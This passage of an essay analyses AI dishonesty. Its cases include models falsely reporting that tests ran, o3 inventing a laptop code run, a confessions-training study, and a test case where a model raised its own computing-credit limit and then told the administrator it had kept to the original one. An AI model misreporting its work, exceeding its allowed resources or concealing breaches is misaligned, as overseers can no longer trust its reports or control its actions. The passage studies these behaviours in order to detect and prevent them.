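Preventing the harm does not require deciding whether a fabrication is a lie, bullshit or an honest error. Looking up the case in a court database exposes a fabricated citation whether it came from a guess or from a stored mistake. Penalising errors in training also helps, but it is less dependable than a lookup when the model rates the citation as almost certain.

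### A claimed test run

A model's false report that it ran a test comes closest to a lie, because the transcript available to the model contradicts the report. In the case of the product that lacked the requested feature, the model also had information that contradicted its claim.

But a model can have information available without using it. For example, o3's story about running code on a laptop could have been an imitation of its pretraining text. The model's reasoning can help distinguish the two explanations. If the reasoning states that no test ran and the reply states that all tests passed, the model represented the truth and stated the opposite. If the reasoning, like the reply, describes the imaginary test as real, the model may have made a sincere mistake, though it would be a strange one for a person to make.

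Asking a model about its answer afterwards provides more evidence. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model answer and then write a report on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer. In the report, the model often admitted to misbehaviour that it had hidden or left out of the answer. In those cases it could identify the problem, so ignorance doesn't explain the original omission, unless the model worked out what had gone wrong only when asked.

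Intention is the hardest condition to establish. Training with a grader that checks only the final answer can make false reports more common without the model planning anything. Evidence of a goal would be stronger if false reports became rarer when the model had reason to expect someone to read the log, or more common when the truth would interfere with its task. In the computing credits case, a model raised its own limit and then told the administrator it had kept to the original one. This case has some of these features, since the false account covered up a specific breach and answered a direct question about it, but it is a single case from a test that pushed the model strongly towards its goal.

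Neither search nor better training data would prevent a model from falsely reporting that it ran a test, because the model isn't missing a fact about the world. The grader needs to compare the report with the tool log and give credit for admitting that a test didn't run. Developers also have reason to be careful about penalising the reasoning itself, because the model could learn to leave "no test ran" out of its reasoning and still make the false claim. They would then lose the best evidence that the model had internally represented the truth.
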